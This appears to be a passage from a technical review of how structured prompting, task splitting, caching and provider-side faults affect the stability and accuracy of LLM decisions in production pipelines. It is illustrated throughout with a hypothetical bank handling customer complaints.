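Lee and Park had each of 12 newer models answer a scenario using their five-field schema, then included that answer as a record in the next prompt. The decision flip rate was 0.069 with the record and 0.385 without it. With the record, the similarity of the full answers fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.966, so the wording varied a little more while the actions varied much less.

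The flip rate fell for all 12 models, and six never changed an action. Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed its action 64% of the time and accounts for more than three quarters of the remaining average. The other 11 models averaged less than 2%. Among 19 older models, the rate with a carried record ranged from 1% to 85%. GPT-4.1 mini, which Lee and Park excluded from the main results because OpenAI was retiring it, changed its action slightly more often with the record than without.

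It is less clear that the structure caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, the same 12 models had a flip rate of only 0.080 in free text. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models saw their earlier answers in that condition. If they did, carrying forward plain prose worked almost as well as carrying forward a structured record. If they didn't, free text was already far more stable than the schema, and the carried record mainly repaired instability the schema had introduced. Either way, the drop from 0.385 to 0.069 overstates what a bank would gain by switching from prose to a structured record.

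The choice of fields may also matter. The sham schema that asked about time and place had a flip rate of 0.419. Lee and Park suggest that such details lead the model to reconsider the situation, but they haven't tested this explanation.

The scenarios have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the record preserves wrong decisions, but another result suggests that it would. When Lee and Park held the first answer fixed and repeated the second turn, the models almost always chose the same action. Most of the variation therefore came from the first answer, and the second turn kept that answer, whatever it was.

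Suppose the bank's model refunds the hotel charge in 70% of first answers and rejects the claim in the other 30%. Two independent answers differ 42% of the time. If the model has its first answer in context on a second turn and changes it only 2% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, the measured flip rate drops from 42% to 2%. But the share of refunds barely changes, from 70% to 69%, and two customers with identical complaints would get different decisions 43% of the time.

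Keeping an earlier answer counts as success in this experiment but as failure in Laban and Hayashi's. Lee and Park added no new facts between turns, so a model had no good reason to change its action. In Laban and Hayashi's split-up tasks, each turn added a fact that could make the earlier answer wrong.

### Earlier mistakes and later ones

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) studied how mistakes spread within a single long answer. They gave more than 50 models six kinds of task, each with exactly one right output, such as multiplying matrices or listing every colour in a passage, so software could check each item in the answer separately.

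When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. The earlier mistakes may have caused the later ones, but a hard problem can also produce errors from start to finish. To separate the two explanations, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial answers and had the models write the next item again. In their task, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G, so an error in one position doesn't change the correct letter for the next.

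Putting errors into the earlier text lowered the chance of a correct next letter by an average of 23 percentage points, and correcting existing errors raised it by 12. Errors anywhere in the answer affected accuracy, and the overall share of errors had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. The researchers inserted random errors, so natural mistakes may do more or less harm. But the experiment shows that visible errors can lower later accuracy even when later steps don't depend on them. A long chain can therefore fail faster than the compounding formula for independent errors predicts.

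Accuracy also fell with length, by 43 points after adjusting for earlier errors. Amit and colleagues call this effect bounded because 95% of the drop came within the first 67 items. Their statistical model predicts that even with every earlier letter correct, accuracy would fall from 92% at the start to 23% at the greatest lengths. They didn't vary length experimentally, so this estimate is less certain than the effect of the edited errors. It suggests that accuracy would still fall in a very long output even if a checker corrected every past mistake.

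Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not visibly change the link between earlier and later errors, and models trained to reason showed the same link. Both comparisons used the models' ordinary answers rather than the edited ones, so they can't rule out a modest benefit. Step-by-step prompts raised overall accuracy somewhat. They may make a first mistake less likely without reducing its effect on later answers.

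This is a reason for the bank to split a batch of complaints into separate calls. If one prompt asks for decisions on 80 complaints, an error on the fifth may affect the sixth, even though the customers are unconnected. Separate calls keep the fifth decision out of the sixth prompt and make each output shorter.

### Misleading histories and lost formats

A bad history can also break the output format. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (Nakatsu and Wang, October 2026) tested two small models that run on a laptop, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model had to give advice in the voice of an anime character and return its assessment in a JSON object. In one of the two tasks, a tired user planned to drink three energy drinks before an investor pitch. The right advice was to avoid caffeine, take a 20-minute nap and use cold water.

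The researchers added a conversation of 8 to 10 turns, full of the character's style, in which the assistant had earlier tolerated an energy drink. They then added a long, anxious user message, and finally examples of how the character speaks. They requested the format but didn't enforce it. One score recorded whether software could find any of the required fields. Another looked for the right advice anywhere in the text, in any format:

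| Added to the prompt | Llama: no usable fields | Llama: content score | Gemma: no usable fields | Gemma: content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.78 | 5% | 0.73 |
| Misleading conversation | 25% | 0.71 | 85% | 0.69 |
| Long user message as well | 80% | 0.33 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Character examples as well | 95% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.47 |

The second row shows the difference between format and content most clearly. With the misleading conversation alone, Gemma failed to produce usable fields in 85% of runs, but its content score barely fell. The models typically continued in the character's voice and left out or broke the JSON object. Adding the long user message lowered the content scores as well, especially for Llama.

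Nakatsu and Wang also report a combined score that fell from 0.67 to 0.15 for Llama. An unreadable answer gets the minimum of 0.15 whatever advice it contains, so this score mixes losses in readability and content. The content score counts keywords, so a model could score points by repeating the correct advice about naps and ice water included in the misleading conversation.

Constrained decoding would probably have prevented most of the format failures. For Gemma, it might have fixed the problem almost completely when only the misleading conversation was added. When the long message was added too, it would have turned many obvious failures into readable objects that lacked much of the right advice.

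To remedy this, the researchers split the task between two calls. The first received the current message and a few measurements, but no history or character, and returned the user's state and a recommended action. The second received a compact record with the required advice, along with the full history, and wrote the reply in character. The first call always produced usable fields, and its outputs were identical regardless of the length of the history. They had to be identical, because the first call's prompt never changed and the researchers fixed the random seed. With no history, the two calls took 28 seconds on Llama, compared with 18 for a single call.

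To test whether splitting the task helps by itself, Nakatsu and Wang also fed the misleading history to the first call. Llama then failed to produce usable fields in 0% to 20% of runs, compared with 25% to 95% when one call did everything. Gemma, the smaller model, failed in at least 90% of runs, no better than with a single call, so it had benefited only from not seeing the history.

The second call received an explicit list of the advice it had to mention, but when its prompt also contained the long user message, Llama's final reply included only 38% of that advice. The list came from fixed rules rather than from the first call's output, so the study doesn't show how often an error in the first call would reach the user.

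In both tasks, the current message and measurements also contained everything the first call needed. A bank's pipeline would have to bring the call note forward from an earlier message.

### Steps out of order

Prescribing steps is another way to control a long task, but models may lose their place in the list. Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) tested this in *RIFT* with rewritten questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each prompt contained between 10 and 300 numbered questions, and each question ended with an instruction to answer a particular question next. Half of the prompts followed numerical order, while the other half used the same questions but made the model jump around the list. The model had to return only the answers, separated by commas.

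The strongest of the six open models, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 85% of questions correctly when asked one at a time, 55% on the ordered lists and 14% on the jumping lists. Qwen3-30B without reasoning dropped from 75% to 40% and then to 2%. The "72%" drop in the paper's abstract refers to this total fall of about 73 percentage points, or 97% of the original accuracy. Reasoning versions of the models did better on the jumping lists, but none got above 14%.

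These figures probably overstate how often the models failed to answer. Jaffe and colleagues compared each list with the expected answers in order, so one skipped question could make many later answers count as wrong. They attribute about half of the failures to answering out of order and to drift in meaning. GPT-OSS-20B's median score was zero even on the ordered lists, although it could answer 73% of the questions, so its failures seem to come more from misplaced answers than from missing knowledge. In a pipeline, however, a correct answer in the wrong position can be as harmful as a wrong answer.

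The bank should therefore avoid a long prompt with instructions such as "if the letter is late, go to step 9". Ordinary code can decide which step comes next and send the model only that step. All six models were most accurate in RIFT's one-question condition, which is the closest match to this design. Those questions were independent, whereas in a real pipeline the code would also have to pass along the facts that the next step needs.

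### Justified and unjustified changes

These experiments suggest that structured prompting can reduce decision reversals made without new facts, keep the steps in order, and prevent irrelevant history from breaking the output format. It can also carry forward a wrong first decision, an omission from a summary, or a mistaken entry in a record.

The bank could detect this by measuring two flip rates on solved complaints. In the first test, it would add messages with no relevant facts after the model's first decision, and the decision should stay the same. In the second, it would add the missing call note after an initial rejection, and the decision should change to a refund. Suppose a carried record cuts the flip rate from 20% to 2% in the first test, but also from 80% to 40% in the second. The record would then have made the model more stable but less accurate when evidence arrives late.

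The contents of the record may affect that trade-off. Lee and Park's record included the chosen action along with the facts, so the model could copy the action on the next turn. The bank could instead carry forward only the dates, amounts and quotations, each with its source, and have the model decide again when a new document arrives. This would give up some protection against random changes, but the model would have no earlier decision to repeat.

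## Reports from working pipelines

Developers who study their own pipelines test structured prompting on realistic tasks, using models that a provider hosts and bills per call. Their reports can expose problems that a controlled experiment leaves out, such as an incomplete answer key or a faulty server. But developers often change several things at once without testing each one separately, and some let a model grade its own work. Three such reports from 2026 come from a children's hospital, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, and a university. None covers months of daily use of a live system.

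### Removing identifying details from medical notes

Hospitals remove names, dates and other identifying details from medical notes before researchers reuse them. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested language models on this task with 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. They scored each pipeline with F1, which combines recall (*R*, the share of identifying details that the pipeline removed) and precision (*P*, the share of its removals that were justified):

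$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

To measure repeatability, they ran three pipelines five times each on ten notes containing 1,758 identifying details. Average F1 was nearly the same for all three, between 0.906 and 0.908, but the spread differed:

| Pipeline | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|
| One call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.002 |
| The same call, then a structured second pass | 0.005 |
| Sonnet removes details, then Claude Opus 4.8 restores any removed by mistake | 0.018 |

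Sonnet ran at a temperature of zero on identical inputs. Palacios and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding differences, routing across different kinds of hardware, and the length of the outputs (20,000 to 33,000 characters), but they didn't measure these causes separately. They also say that infrastructure explains all of the variation, which is doubtful for the pipeline with Opus. Opus doesn't accept a temperature setting, so ordinary random sampling may explain part of that pipeline's larger spread. The number of unjustified removals left after Opus's check ranged from 116 to 327 across runs.

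The structured second pass replaced an earlier version in which the model rewrote the whole note to catch anything it had missed. In three runs of that version on all 100 notes, unjustified removals ranged from 532 to 1,524, and the standard deviation of F1 was 0.043, compared with 0.001 for a single call. The second call sometimes reformatted the note, shortened it or added commentary. Requiring JSON eliminated this problem because the model no longer wrote out the redacted text.

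The figures 0.043 and 0.005 come from tests with different notes, first prompts and numbers of runs, so their ratio doesn't measure the effect of the JSON format. Some of the free-form version's errors may also have come from the scoring software, which compared each output with the original note and could count reformatting as a removal. The structured format made it safe to add a second call, but a single call was still slightly steadier, and its recall was almost as high (0.981, compared with 0.982 for two calls).

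F1 can stay steady while individual results change. At a recall of 0.981, a run misses about 33 of the 1,758 details, and these can differ between runs. Palacios and colleagues checked whether errors recurred in the pipeline with Opus, and found that its unjustified removals were so similar across three runs that a majority vote couldn't filter them out. That pipeline cost about six times as much per note as a single Sonnet call, which cost about $0.009.

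The wording of the task mattered more than the number of calls. With a prompt based on the categories in US privacy law, Sonnet missed 61 details specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" and the name of a building. Naming these kinds of details in the prompt cut the misses to 13, though the researchers had developed the new prompt on the same notes.

The models also removed 414 details that the human annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, confirmed them all as identifying, and marked the same terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes. The original prompt's recall on those notes fell from 0.972 to 0.847 when measured against the corrected answer key. The standard deviation of recall was at most 0.003 under either key, so the model had consistently missed the hospital's own terms, many of which were also absent from the old key. The corrected key may still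 be incomplete because the expert reviewed only terms that a model had flagged.

### Five prompting strategies in industry

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested five ways to make GPT-5's answers more dependable at Trane Technologies, the equipment maker. The tasks included diagnosing a cooling fault and planning a software project. Each strategy had one fixed prompt, which they ran 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. In each run, GPT-5 also answered the prompt directly, and a separate GPT-5 call judged whether the strategy's answer was better, the same or worse:

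| Strategy | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explanations to the sensor data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the work among four single-task calls | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a glossary of technical terms | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeat until two answers are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts, then write from them | 34 | 25 | 41 |

The last strategy, decomposed prompting, did more harm than good. One call turned a long request for a project plan into a list of facts, and a second call wrote the plan from that list without seeing the request. The plans were well formed but often left out monitoring, documentation or security work that the request required. The first call had kept the main components but dropped requirements that applied to the whole project.

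Freeman and colleagues repaired the strategy by giving the writing call the original request as a checklist alongside the facts. The judge preferred the result in 8 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%, so the repair probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The new version still requires an extra call, and the study didn't measure the cost of each strategy.

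All of these numbers are less reliable because GPT-5 was the judge. If it has learned incorrectly that a certain valve fault causes overheating, it may make that claim in an answer and then approve it when judging. It may also favour long answers in its own style, which would help the strategy that added explanations to the sensor data. Running the test 100 times reduces random error but not a bias that affects every verdict. Freeman and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, and a person who reviewed 20 of the sensor-data results broadly agreed with the judge but found it too lenient on wordiness. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call the results directional.

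The verdicts also measure quality relative to a direct answer, not stability. A strategy could win all 100 comparisons with 100 different diagnoses. Measuring stability by similarity can miss important differences. In the study, the strategy that repeated a prompt until two answers were similar sometimes stopped when one project plan included a major task that the other lacked.

### Storing and reusing answers

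Caching makes a pipeline repeatable by storing each model response and returning it when the same request comes again. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) used caching in a pipeline that catalogues the choices researchers make when they analyse data. They gave it 223 analyses of whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. AI agents produced 204 of the analyses and human teams produced 19. The pipeline groups the choices into "forks", which are questions that analysts can answer in different ways, such as how to handle a player whose skin tone nobody rated.

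The service they used offered no control over temperature or the random seed, so their software computes a short code, called a hash, from the prompt, model name, input and output schema. If it has already stored a response under that hash, it returns that response without calling the model. Rerunning an unchanged step therefore gives byte-for-byte identical output.

With the cache empty, the model's output varied again. Balaji and colleagues ran the step that groups choices into forks five times on each of two fixed inputs. The number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317, and the published catalogue has 317. Most of the variation was in rare forks. In two complete builds, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one build also appeared in the other.

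Software repeats a stored answer by copying it, so the repetition is no evidence that the answer is right. Human reviewers found that some forks mixed the question of which variables to include in a statistical model with the question of how to transform them. A cached rerun would return the same mixed forks every time.

If the bank's model refunds the hotel charge in 70% of runs, caching the first answer leaves a 30% chance of storing a wrong rejection. Every later request for that file would return the rejection. Another customer with the same facts but a different name would trigger a new call and might get a refund. Changing one word of the prompt would also trigger a new call, so caching does not fix instability caused by wording.

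The code must cover everything the decision depends on. If it covered only the customer's letter, the cache could return the old rejection even after an employee had added the missing call note. A provider may also point the same model name at a newer version, so Balaji and colleagues record the exact version used for each request.

Caching also saves money. Building the whole catalogue took 2,273 calls and cost $804, while rerunning it from the cache requires no new calls. But the bank should turn the cache off when measuring run-to-run instability, because cached answers will agree 100% of the time.

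### Faults in the served model

Even a carefully designed pipeline depends on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.
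- A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It depended on the batch size and on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Ordinary batch-size effects matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied, but the compiler bug could change a clear decision. Suppose the bank's model gives "refund" a probability of 90%, "reject" 7% and the other two actions 3% between them. If the software drops "refund", the probability of "reject" rises to 70%. The output is still valid JSON with a permitted action, so the format check accepts it.

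The same check would catch a Thai word in the "action" field but not in the "reason" field, where the schema allows any text. It would also miss a well-formed but poorly reasoned answer from the wrong server. Constrained decoding could hide a warning sign by blocking stray characters in the "action" field while leaving other errors in the scores.

No prompt can repair these faults, because a prompt only supplies the text that the model reads. The routing error occurred before the model read the text, and the compiler bug affected the choice of token after the model had computed its scores. Resending a request may help if the fault is intermittent, but less so if it goes to the same faulty server.

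Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect by sampling. If the bank had submitted 100 solved complaints a day while the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, it would have had about a 45% chance each day of not reaching a faulty server. In the worst hour, about 16 of 100 requests would have gone to the wrong server.

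Some faults arise in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a decline in its coding assistant and two related products to three changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* lists them as a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and restrictions in the prompt. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's report, quotes its description of the caching bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Customers who called the model directly were unaffected. The prompt was part of the problem, and Anthropic could fix the prompt without changing the model.

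Some of OpenAI's faults in 2026 were easier to detect than others. In March, OpenAI (2026) reported about 30 minutes of failed and slow requests after an internal system ran too many queued actions at once. A pipeline can easily detect a failed request and retry it later. On 14 August, GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently gave incomplete, malformed or unexpected responses for about 10.5 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of the incident notice on an outage-tracking site. A format check would have caught the malformed responses, but not necessarily an unexpected answer in the correct format.

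Customers often can't tell whether a change in a model's behavior comes from a fault. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 mini, and Lee and Park began collecting data on the model two days later. When they carried its structured answer forward, its decision flip rate rose from 23.1% to 28.1%, while the rate fell for the other newer models. They suggest that OpenAI may have changed the model or its servers as the retirement approached, but they have no documentation of this. With eight scenarios and ten repetitions, the difference of five percentage points could also be due to chance.

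Lee and Park excluded GPT-4.1 mini partly because of this unusual result, though they also report results that include it. They had no measurements from before the announcement, so they couldn't check whether the model had become less stable. A bank could avoid this problem by testing the same solved complaints regularly from the day it adopts a model, with the cache turned off.
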